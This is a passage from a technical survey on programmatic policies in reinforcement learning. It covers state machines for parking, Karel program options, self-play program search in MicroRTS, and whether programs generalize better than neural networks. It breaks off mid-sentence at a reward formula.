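A program also needs to keep track of what it is in the middle of doing, and a bigger library of functions doesn't help with that. For example, a car leaving a tight parking space has to go forward and back several times, and a space tighter than any in training takes more of these moves. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) gave programs a small memory for tracking the current phase of such tasks. These programs kept working on test tasks where most neural networks failed, but none had to remember more than four different phases. Later work on Karel used whole programs as the phases, with a neural network choosing which to run next, and handled tasks of thousands of steps.

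### One observation, two correct actions

Suppose a car is halfway between the parked cars in front of it and behind it. If it is on its way forward it should keep going forward, and if it is backing up it should keep backing up. A memoryless policy has only one action for each observation, so it can't do both. Here is an attempt:

```
if front_gap <= 0.31: go back
else: go forward
```

The car drives up to the one in front and backs up for one time step. The gap is then larger than 0.31, so the car drives forward again and never gets out.

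The car's heading changes a little with every move, so a more complicated policy could use the heading to tell the moves apart. But that policy would have to learn the right action for each heading, and a tighter space produces headings that never came up in training.

Very little memory is enough to solve this. Rajabpour and colleagues point out that even a decision tree could produce the repetition if its observation included the last action. Inala and colleagues use a state machine policy, which has three parts:

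- a small set of modes, including a start mode and an end mode
- an action rule for each mode
- a switching condition for each pair of modes, which tests the current observation

At every step, the policy applies its current mode's rule and checks the conditions for leaving that mode. If none holds, it stays in that mode. If several hold, it makes the switch whose condition holds by the largest margin. Such policies belong to a wider class called finite-memory policies, which *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) defines to allow random switches as well.

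Inala and colleagues call their goal inductive generalization, which means solving tasks that need any number of repetitions, including more than the policy made in training. They measure it by training on one set of starting conditions and testing on another that includes more extreme conditions.

### Getting out of a parking space

Their method found this machine for parking:

| Mode | Velocity | Steering | When it switches |
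|---|---|---|---|
| 1: forward and left | 2.4 | 0.35 | to mode 2 when the front gap is at most 0.31; to mode 3 when the sideways position is at most −1.13 |
| 2: back and right | −2.0 | −0.09 | to mode 1 when the rear gap is at most 0.33 |
| 3: forward and right | 1.6 | −0.35 | to the end when the heading is at most 1.58 |

At a sideways position of −1.13, the car is far enough out to clear the one in front. A heading of 1.58 radians is 90.5 degrees, almost exactly parallel to the lane.

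In a wide space, the car reaches −1.13 on its first move forward, so the machine goes from mode 1 straight to mode 3. In a tight space the front gap closes first. The headings in this example are invented:

| Move | Mode | Heading afterwards | What ends the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 98° | the front gap falls to 0.31 |
| 2 | 2 | 100° | the rear gap falls to 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 108° | the front gap falls to 0.31 |
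| 4 | 2 | 110° | the rear gap falls to 0.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 120° | the sideways position reaches −1.13 |
| 6 | 3 | 90.5° | the car is parallel to the lane |

Steering right in reverse swings the nose to the left, so the car turns further left on each of the first five moves, until it points far enough outward to get past the car in front. In an even tighter space, the car only needs more rounds of modes 1 and 2, and none of the numbers in the machine has to change.

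### A teacher without loops

Imitating a recorded expert, as NDPS does, is harder here because the recording may show the same observation once with "forward" and once with "back", without including the mode that explains the difference. Making the switches probabilistic makes gradient descent possible, but Inala and colleagues found that it still gets stuck in local optima.

Their solution, adaptive teaching, begins with policies that have no loops. A teacher solves each starting position separately with a fixed list of actions and durations, such as forward and left for 1.2 seconds, then back and right for 0.9 seconds. Such a list has no conditions, so a numerical optimizer can tune it using a model of the car's physics. The student is a state machine that has to reproduce all of the teacher's lists. The two take turns:

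```
teacher:  τ_k  =  argmax  λ R(τ) + log p(τ | π, x_k)      for each starting state x_k
student:  π    =  argmax  Σ log p(τ_k | π, x_k)           over all the teacher's runs
```

Here τ is a run and R is its reward, which is 0 if the car reaches the goal safely and negative otherwise. The last term in each line contains the probability that the student π would produce that run. During training, the student's constants are random draws around a mean, so its runs have probabilities. The weight λ was 100 in all the experiments.

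The second term in the teacher's objective keeps its solutions simple enough for the student to copy. Suppose one list has a perfect reward of 0 but a log-probability of −20, for a total of −20. Another stops slightly short of the goal, with a reward of −0.05 and a log-probability of −8, for a total of 100 × (−0.05) − 8 = −13. The teacher selects the second because its total is higher. PROPEL also keeps its teacher close to its student, by limiting how far the network can change the program's actions.

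Both objectives come from a single inequality:

```
log E[ exp(λR) ]  ≥  E_q[ λ R(τ) + log p(τ | π) − log q(τ) ]
```

The left-hand side scores the student's own runs, and q is the distribution of the teacher's runs. The student and the teacher take turns raising the right-hand side, which raises a lower bound on the student's score. Calculating p exactly would mean considering an unlimited number of possible runs, so Inala and colleagues sample runs from the student, keep the ten best, and adjust the teacher's list to be closer to them.

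Two starting positions illustrate the process. The teacher earned the maximum reward of 0 from both positions in every round. The student scored −0.30 and −0.36 after one round, and −0.15 and −0.04 after two.

### Folding a list into a loop

To learn from the teacher's lists, the student has to work out which mode each segment belongs to. With ten lists of ten segments and four modes, there are 4¹⁰⁰ possible answers. The student therefore uses expectation maximization, a standard method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden:

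1. For each segment, estimate the probability that each mode produced it, by comparing the segment's action and duration with what the mode would do.
2. Set each mode's action to the average of the segments' actions, weighted by those probabilities.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 several times, then fit the switching conditions.

Suppose a list has three segments with velocities of 2.5, −2.0 and 2.3. The first and third are similar, so both go to mode 1, whose velocity becomes 2.4. The middle one goes to mode 2. To reproduce the list, the machine has to switch from mode 1 to mode 2 and back, which gives it a loop that the teacher's list doesn't have.

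For each switch, the search tries every sensor with both ≤ and ≥, and an optimizer sets the threshold. A good test stays false until the teacher's segment ends, then becomes true. If the teacher stopped driving forward at front gaps of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32, the threshold should come out near 0.31. If one test isn't enough, the search adds another to the best condition so far.

### Longer courses and heavier pendulums

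Inala and colleagues' main experiments covered six control tasks:

| Task | Training | Test | Modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car leaving a parking space | 12–13.5 m between the parked cars | 11–12 m | 3 |
| Quadcopter avoiding obstacles | 40 m course | 80 m | 2 |
| Quadcopter, unseen but regularly spaced obstacles | 60 m course | 120 m | 2 |
| Pendulum | 1–1.5 kg | 1.5–5 kg | 2 |
| CartPole | 5 seconds, pole length 0.5 | 300 seconds, pole length 1.0 | 2 |
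| Swimming robot | segments of length 1 | segments of length 0.75 | 4 |

They compared the state machines with two neural networks, a feed-forward network and an LSTM, which has its own memory. Both were trained with PPO for 10 million steps. A third baseline optimized the state machine directly, without a teacher. They scored each policy by the share of 1,000 runs that reached the goal safely.

The state machines succeeded in every test run on four tasks. On the two quadcopter tasks they sometimes crashed, but only near the end of the course. The feed-forward networks mostly did well in training but failed many of the tests. They generalized on the pendulum and the swimming robot, but were slower than the state machines. The robot took about 45 seconds to swim 10 units with a network, compared with 35 with a state machine. On two extra tasks, Acrobot and MountainCar, both kinds of policy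 generalized, though the state machine took about a third longer than the network on MountainCar.

The state machine differs from the networks in having so few parts that it can hardly avoid reusing them. Memory alone doesn't explain these results, because the LSTMs also have memory, yet they often did poorly even in training and generalized worse than the networks without it. For parking, the feed-forward network also received the previous step's readings, and it did not learn the training task well without them.

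The results also depend on picking a good run. Inala and colleagues trained each method five times and tested the version that did best in training. In a 2025 rerun of the parking task by Rajabpour and colleagues, only two of 30 state machines solved every test case. The teacher also needs a model of the physics, which the networks did not have. Inala and colleagues consider this a minor advantage, since most of the networks were nearly perfect in training without it.

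### Why loops and extra modes are hard to find

Carvalho and colleagues note that programs with internal state, such as those with `while` loops, can be harder to learn than stateless ones. One reason is that a loop is useless until all its parts work. If the parking machine had no switch from mode 2 back to mode 1, the car would back into the car behind it, even if every other condition were right. The baseline without a teacher had to get all the parts right at once, and it did poorly even in training. Adaptive teaching avoids this by solving the task first and then looking for repetition in the solution.

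But this only works if the training tasks are moderately difficult. If every space were wide, the teacher would never have to back up, and the student would have no repetition to copy. If every space were extremely tight, the teacher would need a very long list of segments, and its optimizer slows down as the list grows.

Extra modes make the search harder still. Trivedi and colleagues observe that a state machine's complexity can grow with the square of the number of modes. Leaving out the start and end, a machine with n modes has n(n − 1) possible switches, and each may be present or absent:

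| Modes | Possible switches | Possible structures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 64 |
| 4 | 12 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 90 | about 10²⁷ |

Each switch in a state machine also needs a sensor and a threshold. Inala and colleagues warn that learning the right structure for a large machine could take an exponential amount of training data, and recommend state machines only for tasks that need a few modes.

### A program in every mode

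A state machine can also do more without extra modes if each mode does more. In *Program Machine Policy*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2023) combined state machines with program synthesis by using a whole Karel program as a mode. Their 2024 version, the Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework (HIPO), uses three or five programs, depending on the task. Lin and colleagues find these programs one at a time by searching a LEAPS latent space with the cross-entropy method, and they look for three qualities in the programs.

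The first is effectiveness, meaning that a program earns reward by itself. The second is diversity. The search multiplies a candidate's score by

```
sigmoid( − largest cosine similarity to a program already chosen )
```

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A near-copy of an earlier program therefore has its score multiplied by 0.27, and an unrelated program by 0.50. If the near-copy's original score is 0.6 and the unrelated program's is 0.4, their final scores are 0.16 and 0.20, so the search ranks the unrelated program higher.

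The third quality is compatibility. A program that leaves the robot stuck in a corner may score well alone but make the next program perform badly. The search therefore runs each candidate in random sequences with the programs already chosen, averages the reward of those sequences, and applies the diversity multiplier to that average.

A neural network then learns the transition function with PPO. It receives the whole grid and the last program, and outputs a probability for each program that could run next and for stopping. The chosen program runs until it finishes or reaches a limit of 220 calls.

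### Tasks that take thousands of steps

Lin and colleagues designed five Karel tasks that require more than 3,000 actions, while earlier tasks took at most 500. The table shows average returns over five seeds. The "single actions" column gives results for a version of HIPO whose modes are the robot's five basic actions instead of programs.

| Task | What the robot must repeat | Neural network | Single actions | Hill climbing | HIPO |
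|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seesaw | fetch markers from two rooms in turn | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Up-N-Down | climb up and down stairs to fetch markers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Farmer | fill the grid with markers, then clear it | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Inf-DoorKey | pick up and put down markers in four rooms in turn | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Inf-Harvester | collect markers that keep reappearing | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

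HIPO did best on the four tasks where the robot must alternate between different jobs. On Inf-Harvester, which repeats one job, hill climbing with a single program did better. Tests with 32 seeds ranked the two methods the same way on every task. HIPO took 48 to 72 hours of computation per task, compared with 24 for the neural network.

Both the programs and the transition function mattered. Choosing the next program at random gave 0.15 on Inf-Harvester and at most 0.02 elsewhere. On Farmer, searching for programs that were both diverse and compatible gave 0.62, compared with 0.03 for diversity alone and 0.14 for compatibility alone.

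Lin and colleagues then made three of the tasks up to 16 times longer without retraining. Farmer went from 10 to 160 rounds of filling and clearing. In Inf-Harvester, the chance that a new marker appears after each pickup rose from 1/2 to 31/32, which raises the expected number of markers per cell from 2 to 32. HIPO's returns fell much less than the other methods' on Farmer and Inf-DoorKey, and its longest run lasted 48,000 steps. On Inf-Harvester, HIPO, the neural network and the single-action version all lost very little.

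Repeating a behaviour for longer is an easier kind of generalization than the parking task requires. Each round of Farmer begins with the same signal, a marker in the top right corner, on a grid of the same size. The transition network has to keep making familiar choices for longer, whereas a tighter parking space puts the car in positions it never reached in training.

### What the neural transition function hides

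In the parking machine, a reader can see both what the car does in each mode and what makes it change mode. HIPO's programs show only what the agent does in each mode. In one Inf-DoorKey run, the network chose programs 5, 3, 5, 3, 1, 4, 4, 2, 5, 4 and 5. Lin and colleagues can explain what each program contributes. For example, programs 1 and 5 pick up markers, and program 2 moves between rooms. But a reader can't tell from the sequence why program 4 ran twice in a row, or what would have run if a marker had been somewhere else, so Lin and colleagues call the policy "only partially or locally interpretable".

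To make the choices easier to follow, they extracted a state machine from the trained network by compressing each view of the grid into one of a small number of codes. The resulting diagram shows which program follows which, but its conditions are codes, from O1 to O4 for Inf-Harvester and from O1 to O31 for Farmer. These are harder to interpret than a condition such as `front_gap <= 0.31`. To find out what makes the robot stop filling the grid and start clearing it, a reader would first have to work out which grids share each code. Using fewer codes gives a simpler diagram, but the extracted machine may then perform worse than the network.

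## How are programs for two-player strategy games found?

In nearly all the tasks so far, the environment stayed the same while the search improved the program. In a two-player game, the opponent is part of the environment, so the same program can score well or badly depending on whom it plays. Search methods therefore have programs play each other, and the choice of opponents strongly affects which programs they find. In a simulated tournament of the real-time strategy game MicroRTS, programs found this way beat the hand-written programs that had won two competitions. They have also beaten a neural agent, though mostly on maps the agent had not trained for.

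### Commanding many units at once

A MicroRTS match takes place on a grid. Each player's workers collect resources and build bases, which train more workers, and barracks, which train light, heavy and ranged combat units. The goal is to eliminate the opponent's units. Both players command all their units at the same time instead of taking turns. If a player has ten units and each can do six things, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible combinations of orders at a single step. The organizers of the MicroRTS AI competition wanted to study such problems without the engineering that a commercial game like StarCraft requires. They make the game deterministic and fully observable, and they let entrants use a simulator to plan ahead.

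The policy language avoids most of those combinations by looping over the units and giving each one a command. The version in Medeiros, Aleixo and Lelis (2022), in *What can we Learn Even From the Weakest?*, has loops, `if` statements, 14 tests and seven commands. Their search found this strategy for a 24 × 24 map (names slightly changed):

```
for unit in units:
    if not unit.is_worker:
        unit.move_to(ally, least_healthy)
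    unit.train(Ranged)
for unit in units:
    unit.attack_if_in_range()
    unit.build(Barracks)
for unit in units:
    unit.harvest(4)
    unit.attack(least_healthy)
```

Later lines cannot replace an order a unit already has, so earlier lines take priority. In the first loop, combat units move towards their weakest ally, which keeps the army together, and any barracks trains ranged units. In the second, units attack enemies within range, and a worker builds a barracks. In the third, four workers harvest, and units without an order attack the enemy closest to elimination. The program builds only one barracks, even though it sets no limit, because once it has one, all resources go into ranged units.

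Medeiros and colleagues explain that the combat units do attack, although the first loop, read literally, would prevent this by giving each of them a move that nothing can replace. The move command presumably gives no order to a unit that is already beside its target. Even a program this short is hard to follow without knowing what its commands do in such cases. The program won all its matches against COAC, the hand-written winner of the 2020 competition.

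### A score that depends on the opponent

A strategy that beats COAC can still lose to other opponents, because light units counter ranged ones, ranged units counter heavy ones, and heavy units counter light ones. Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, measured this effect with a neural network that follows commands about which units to train. With ranged units, it won every game against COAC. Against ObiBotKenobi, another hand-written entrant, it won all seven games with light units, but only one of eight when it switched from light to ranged units mid-game.

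A program is therefore only as good as its result against the opponent that suits it least:

```
best program  =  argmax over p of  ( min over q of  U(p, q) )
```

U(p, q) is the result of program p against program q, both written in the policy language. No search can test a candidate against every possible q, so self-play methods build a pool of opponents round by round. In each round, they fix some opponents from the pool and search for a best response, the program that does best against them. With the opponents fixed, this is an ordinary policy search, which hill climbing can do. The methods differ in which opponents they use.

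### Rock, paper, scissors

Iterated best response uses only the latest opponent, while fictitious play uses all the opponents so far, equally often. Double oracle records how the strategies found so far do against each other and computes an equilibrium of the game restricted to those strategies. An equilibrium is a mixture of strategies for each side that neither side can improve on by changing alone. Double oracle then uses each opponent as often as it appears in the mixture.

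Here are all three on rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock:

| Round | Iterated best response | Fictitious play | Double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | faces rock, adds paper | faces rock, adds paper | faces rock, adds paper |
| 2 | faces paper, adds scissors | faces rock and paper, adds paper | faces paper, adds scissors |
| 3 | faces scissors, adds rock | faces one rock and two papers, adds scissors | faces all three equally, cannot improve |

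In rock-paper-scissors, iterated best response returns to rock after three rounds and repeats the cycle forever. Fictitious play instead responds to a pool of all earlier strategies. In its second round, against rock and paper, playing paper wins once and draws once, for an average of 0.5, while scissors wins once and loses once, for an average of 0. Over many rounds, the pool approaches equal shares of the three. Every candidate has to play the whole pool, so if hill climbing tests 1,000 edits per step against 20 opponents, each step takes 20,000 matches instead of 1,000.

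Double oracle reaches the equal mixture after adding only two strategies. In the second round it faces only paper, because paper never does worse than rock when those are the only choices. But it has to play each new strategy against the old ones to fill in its table of results, and the equilibrium can leave out opponents that the search still needs. *Choosing Well Your Opponents* (Moraes, Aleixo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the second problem with a game called Poachers and Rangers. Poachers attack some of the gates of a park, and the rangers win if they guard every gate under attack. Suppose one poacher program attacks gates 1, 2 and 3, another attacks 1, 2 and 5, and no ranger program guards gate 5 yet. The second attack beats every ranger program so far, so the equilibrium uses it alone. The next ranger program then has to guard gates 1, 2 and 5, but it can leave gate 3 unguarded.

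### Dropping the redundant opponents

Local Learner, the method that Moraes and colleagues propose, starts by using every opponent and drops those that add nothing. One round goes as follows:

1. Search for the program that does best against the current set of opponents, and keep a record of every candidate tested on the way.
2. Play the result against all earlier opponents, including any dropped ones. If a dropped opponent beats it, put that opponent back and search again.
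3. From the record, find a small group of opponents that between them beat every candidate that lost to anyone. Drop the rest.
4. Add the new program to its own side's set, and switch sides.

Suppose a search for a poacher program faces three ranger programs and tests four attacks:

| Attack | Guards gate 2 | Guards gates 1 and 2 | Guards gate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gate 1 | poachers win | rangers win | poachers win |
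| gate 2 | rangers win | rangers win | poachers win |
| gate 3 | poachers win | poachers win | rangers win |
| gate 4 | poachers win | poachers win | poachers win |

The attack on gate 4 is the best response. The program that guards only gate 2 stops no attacks beyond those its neighbour in the table stops, so Local Learner drops it, and each later candidate plays one fewer match. Finding the smallest group of opponents that together beat the same candidates is a hard problem in general, so Local Learner chooses greedily, repeatedly adding the opponent that beats the most candidates the group doesn't yet beat. The check in step 2 can also take a lot of computation, because in the worst case it repeats the search once for every strategy in the pool.

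### Three games and a tournament

Moraes and colleagues ran all four methods with the same hill-climbing search. In Poachers and Rangers, the perfect ranger strategy is obvious, but its program is long and hard to find because it needs an instruction for every gate. Local Learner guarded more gates after far fewer games than the other methods. Fictitious play came second and iterated best response last. In Climbing Monkeys, by contrast, the monkey that climbs higher wins, so beating the latest opponent is enough. Fictitious play did worst there because it kept playing monkeys it could already beat, and the other three methods did equally well. On MicroRTS, Local Learner was never worse than the others and often much better.

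They then held a simulated tournament on seven maps. The entrants included COAC, Mayari (the hand-written winner of the 2021 competition) and two older scripts. They ran each self-play method eight times and entered the best of its eight programs. The winning rate counts a draw as half a win.

| Entrant | Against COAC | Against Mayari | Against all entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Learner | 76% | 66% | 72% |
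| Double oracle | 70% | 55% | 67% |
| Fictitious play | 63% | 64% | 63% |
| Mayari | 91% | – | 62% |
| Iterated best response | 48% | 49% | 46% |
| COAC | – | 9% | 43% |

The searches had trained only against their own programs, so COAC and Mayari were new opponents. Double oracle and fictitious play also beat both of them, while iterated best response won about as often as it lost. Most of the improvement therefore came from keeping more than one opponent to train against. Local Learner made a smaller further gain by selecting its opponents more carefully, and won 59% against fictitious play and 57% against double oracle.

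Local Learner returns only the last program it finds. Moraes and colleagues justify this by assuming that one strategy dominates the rest. That assumption is false for rock-paper-scissors, where every fixed choice loses to another. A MicroRTS program can do better than a fixed choice because it can detect which units the opponent is training and respond. It is unknown whether any program in this language can respond well enough to beat every other program.

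### Learning from a player who always loses

Early in a search, almost every program loses. Small changes to a losing program usually produce another losing program, so hill climbing can't use wins and losses as a guide. Medeiros and colleagues get past this by having the search imitate a recorded player, even a bad one. Two of the players they used in MicroRTS were A3N, which plans its moves by tree search, and Ranged Rush, a simple script. Neither beat COAC on the maps in the experiment.

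The search still ranks programs by their wins against COAC, but breaks ties by how closely each program's production matches the recorded player's. For each type of unit, the match is

```
1 − |n − n'| / max(n, n')
```

where n and n' are the numbers of units that the two players trained. If the recorded player trained eight ranged units, a program that trains two scores 0.25 and one that trains six scores 0.75. Both programs may have lost every match, but the search can now prefer the second, which is better at turning resources into an army. Once some programs start to win, wins decide the ranking.

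The imitation serves as a loose sketch, a full program whose structure the search can keep or replace. Medeiros and colleagues used simulated annealing, a variant of hill climbing that sometimes accepts a worse program, but less often as the search goes on. With up to two days on one processor, the search never beat COAC on the 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 maps without imitation, but did with it, even when it imitated A3N.

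Comparing production worked better than comparing individual actions. A player may build a barracks only once in a match, so a program that never builds one can still match almost all the recorded actions. Comparing results also worked better than comparing actions in Can't Stop, a dice game about when to stop rolling. A player that chose at random won 2.8% of its games against a strong hand-written strategy. Programs that imitated the results of the random player's games won 24% on average, and using the imitation as a starting point raised this to 52%.

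These searches used the same opponent, COAC, for both training and scoring. That made their task easier than Local Learner's, which was to beat COAC without training against it.

### Edits that change behaviour

Edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged waste matches. Moraes and Lelis built a library of program fragments that reduced the number of such edits from about 190 to about 10, with 1,000 neighbours per step. In the full search, one edit in five still used random code from the grammar so that the search could reach every program.

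Each method could play up to 30,000 games on the Barricades map. The strongest alternative to using the library was a search that started from the best program for an earlier map. Moraes and Lelis expected this search to do well because Aleixo and Lelis had found in 2023 that programs in this language carry over well between maps. On Chambers, its starting program was already strong, but the search with the library quickly caught up and finished ahead. The comparison between these two methods is fair because both first needed a full self-play run on the earlier map, whereas the plain search had no such run.

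InnateCoder takes its fragments from programs written by a language model and doesn't need the earlier map. Some of these fragments assign units to collect resources or train other units, which other searches have to discover by playing. The language models were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and newer ones may write much stronger programs. In LLM Skirmish, a contest in a different strategy game, language models write complete scripts and revise them over five rounds based on their results. The MicroRTS LLM Competition of 2026 scores language models against six scripted opponents.

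### Programs against neural agents

A neural agent typically receives 27 features for each map cell, or 6,912 numbers on a 16 × 16 map, according to *CausalXRL* (2026). It gives orders to individual units, so it can learn the fine control in combat that the policy language lacks. An early agent, from *Gym-μRTS* (2021), took 63 hours to train and won 91% of its matches on a single map, where it always started in the same corner. Networks, too, depend on the opponents they practise against. The agent had most trouble with Droplet, which usually destroyed its first barracks. The other opponents rarely did this, and the agent would keep trying to build a barracks until it had no resources left.

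*A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) describes RAISocketAI, which in 2023 became the first deep reinforcement learning agent to win the microRTS competition. It regularly beat the two previous winners in a benchmark without performance constraints. The 2024 winner, TMA, was again written by hand. It uses fixed rules to switch between four scripts (Leenders et al.).

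Moraes and Lelis tested programs from their library search against RAISocketAI and the two earlier winners. These are the programs' winning rates:

| Map | Had RAISocketAI trained on it? | Against COAC | Against Mayari | Against RAISocketAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoWhereToRun, 9 × 8 | yes | 55% | 58% | 41% |
| letMeOut, 16 × 8 | no | 73% | 60% | 88% |
| itsNotSafe, 15 × 14 | no | 100% | 95% | 100% |
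| Barricades, 24 × 24 | no | 45% | 65% | 98% |
| Chambers, 32 × 32 | no | 38% | 48% | 100% |
| BloodBath, 64 × 64 | yes | 68% | 90% | 100% |

(For letMeOut, the paper's main text swaps the last two figures. The appendix's version, used here, is consistent with the opponents' own scores.)

The programs won 88% of the time against RAISocketAI on average, but the comparison favored them. The search made new programs for each map, while on four of the six maps RAISocketAI used a network trained on another map of the same size. Of the two maps it had trained on, RAISocketAI did better on the small one than on the large one, where it produced many workers and had fewer resources left for combat units.

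Moraes and colleagues ran a similar test of InnateCoder on four maps, using nine randomly chosen programs for each source of fragments.

| Source of fragments | Against COAC | Against Mayari | Against RAISocketAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 71% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 | 44% | 58% | 70% |
| Both | 70% | 46% | 73% |

Combining the fragments helped against two opponents but hurt against the third, Mayari. Moraes and colleagues point out that none of the three is limited to the policy language. Self-play prepares a program for opponents that can be written in that language, so getting better at self-play doesn't guarantee better results against other opponents.

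Newer networks beat the hand-written winners more decisively than these programs do, at least on one map. Leenders and colleagues trained an ordinary PPO network on that map against COAC, Mayari and TMA, and it won at least 98% of its games against each of them. It lost 99% of its games against RAISocketAI, which it had not trained against. A second network, trained to follow strategic commands, did better against RAISocketAI but still lost about two thirds of the games. The test included no synthesized programs, so it doesn't show how they would do against the newer networks.

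### What would a fair comparison need?

Both sides would have to prepare on the same maps and against the same opponents, then play on new maps against new opponents. The MicroRTS AI competition already does part of this. Its *General Rules* (2025) list the public maps in advance, and the 2024 edition also ranked entrants on hidden maps. Both sides should also get the same time per decision, since a short program can respond almost instantly and a large network may not.

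The comparison would also need equal computing budgets, or results at several budgets. Moraes and colleagues say that RAISocketAI used more computation for training than InnateCoder, but they don't report results with equal amounts. The number of training runs matters too. Leenders and colleagues trained each of their networks once, whereas Moraes and Lelis ran six searches per map, entered the best program and repeated the whole process five times. Picking the best of six gives the programs an advantage unless the networks are selected the same way.

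Even then, either side could win because of the commands available to it rather than how well it chooses among them. The policy language has ready-made commands such as `harvest` and `attack`, but no fine control of units. A neural agent that orders each unit directly has that control but has to learn everything else. The command-following network of Leenders and colleagues suggests a way to separate the two effects. A synthesized program and a neural network could be compared on how well they choose from the same set of strategic commands, with the same trained controller carrying them out.

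## Do programs generalize better than neural networks?

Early experiments suggested that programs generalize much better than neural networks. A policy generalizes out of distribution if it still performs well on tasks that differ systematically from its training tasks, such as an unfamiliar race track or a much larger grid. In 2025, Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined the racing, Karel and parking experiments behind this claim. They found that networks can generalize too, if their reward makes them drive more cautiously or if they receive fewer inputs. These changes removed most of the programs' apparent advantage in racing and Karel, but the parking experiments still offer some evidence that programs generalize better.

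### Unseen tracks and blocked sensors

Verma and colleagues trained each policy on one track and raced it on two others of similar difficulty. The NDPS programs finished all four unseen tracks, and the networks finished none.

| Trained on | Tested on | Program's lap time | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | CG track 2 | 1:40.57 | crashed after 1,608 m |
| CG-Speedway-1 | E-Road | 1:51.59 | crashed after 1,902 m |
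| Aalborg | Alpine-2 | 3:16.68 | crashed after 1,688 m |
| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | 3:19.77 | crashed after 3,232 m |

The networks had learned to drive to some extent. The one on Ruudskogen crashed 42 metres before the end of its first 3,274-metre lap.

In another test, the sensors for engine speed and track position failed at random during the race, and the network crashed almost immediately. Verma and colleagues chose these two sensors because the programs depend on them, so the choice seems to favour the network, which had 27 others.

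| Distance before crashing | CG-Speedway-1, blocked 50% of the time | CG-Speedway-1, 90% | Aalborg, 50% | Aalborg, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 1,976 m | 200 m | 1,477 m | 287 m |
| Network | 21 m | 17 m | 71 m | 20 m |

The form of the program may explain part of this. If a blocked sensor reads 0 while the car is at position 0.10, the derivative term in the steering rule quoted earlier jumps to about +5 when the reading disappears and −5 when it returns. The simulator clips these commands to full left and full right, and each lasts only 20 milliseconds, so they roughly cancel. Rajabpour and colleagues did not repeat the blocked-sensor test, and its result remains the programs' clearest advantage in racing.

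### Twenty pairs of tracks

The 2019 tests of PROPEL were much larger, covering every pairing of five tracks with 25 seeds for each training track. Each entry gives the median lap time in seconds, first for the PROPEL program and then for the network. "Crash" means that more than half of the seeds crashed.

| Trained on | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
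| G-Track | – | 124 / crash | both crash | both crash | both crash |
| E-Road | 102 / 92 | – | both crash | both crash | both crash |
| Aalborg | 201 / 91 | 228 / crash | – | 217 / crash | both crash |
| Ruudskogen | 131 / crash | 135 / crash | both crash | – | both crash |
| Alpine-2 | 222 / crash | 231 / crash | 184 / crash | both crash | – |

The programs transferred in 10 of the 20 pairs, and the networks in two. The networks were faster in both of those pairs, and on G-Track the networks trained on Aalborg took less than half as long as the programs.

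Much of the difference comes from the last two rows. Most networks crashed on Ruudskogen and Alpine-2 during training, so they had little to transfer. Without those rows, the programs transferred in five of 12 pairs and the networks in two. This comparison is still biased towards the programs, because 22 of the 25 programs had learned to finish Aalborg but only 15 of the networks had.

Regression trees, PROPEL's other policy language, were about as fast as the networks on the three easier tracks and transferred in three of the same 12 pairs. The slower PID programs transferred in five. This suggests that speed matters at least as much as whether the policy is a program.

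How well a program generalizes also depends on the program the search starts from. PROPEL's hand-written starting controller never crashed on any of the five tracks. After PROPEL improved it on one track, most of the resulting programs crashed on half of the other tracks, so making the controller faster also made it less general.

### Karel on much larger grids

LEAPS learned its Karel programs on 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 grids, then ran them unchanged on 100 × 100 grids. The table shows the average return on the small and large grids. One of the networks receives the whole grid. The other is an LSTM, a network with its own memory, and receives only the robot's local perceptions, as a program does.

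| Task | LEAPS program | Network with the whole grid | LSTM with local perceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.63 → 0.15 |
| FourCorners | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.36 → 0.37 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 |

The programs transferred perfectly on StairClimber and Maze, but on Harvester they failed as completely as the networks. The whole-grid network's zeros reflect a failure to learn on large grids rather than a failure to transfer. Its input has a fixed size, so it could not run on a larger grid, and the LEAPS experiments retrained it from scratch there. A fully convolutional network accepts grids of any size, so it gives a proper test of transfer. It did no better, falling from 0.97 to 0.01 on Maze.

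Another LEAPS test kept the grid small but used only a fraction of the possible marker layouts for training. With 5% of the layouts, LEAPS scored 0.67 on TopOff, while the whole-grid network scored 0.13. On Harvester, however, LEAPS scored 0.01 and the LSTM scored 0.31, which shows that programs can also depend too much on their training examples.

### Rewarding a network for caution

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the racing programs transferred because they were slow. On Aalborg, the 2018 program averaged 16 metres per second and the network 24. A slower car has more time to react to a bend sharper than any in training.

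To test this, they trained networks with a more cautious reward:

```
reward  =  β · V · cos θ  −  |V · sin θ|  −  V · |d|
```

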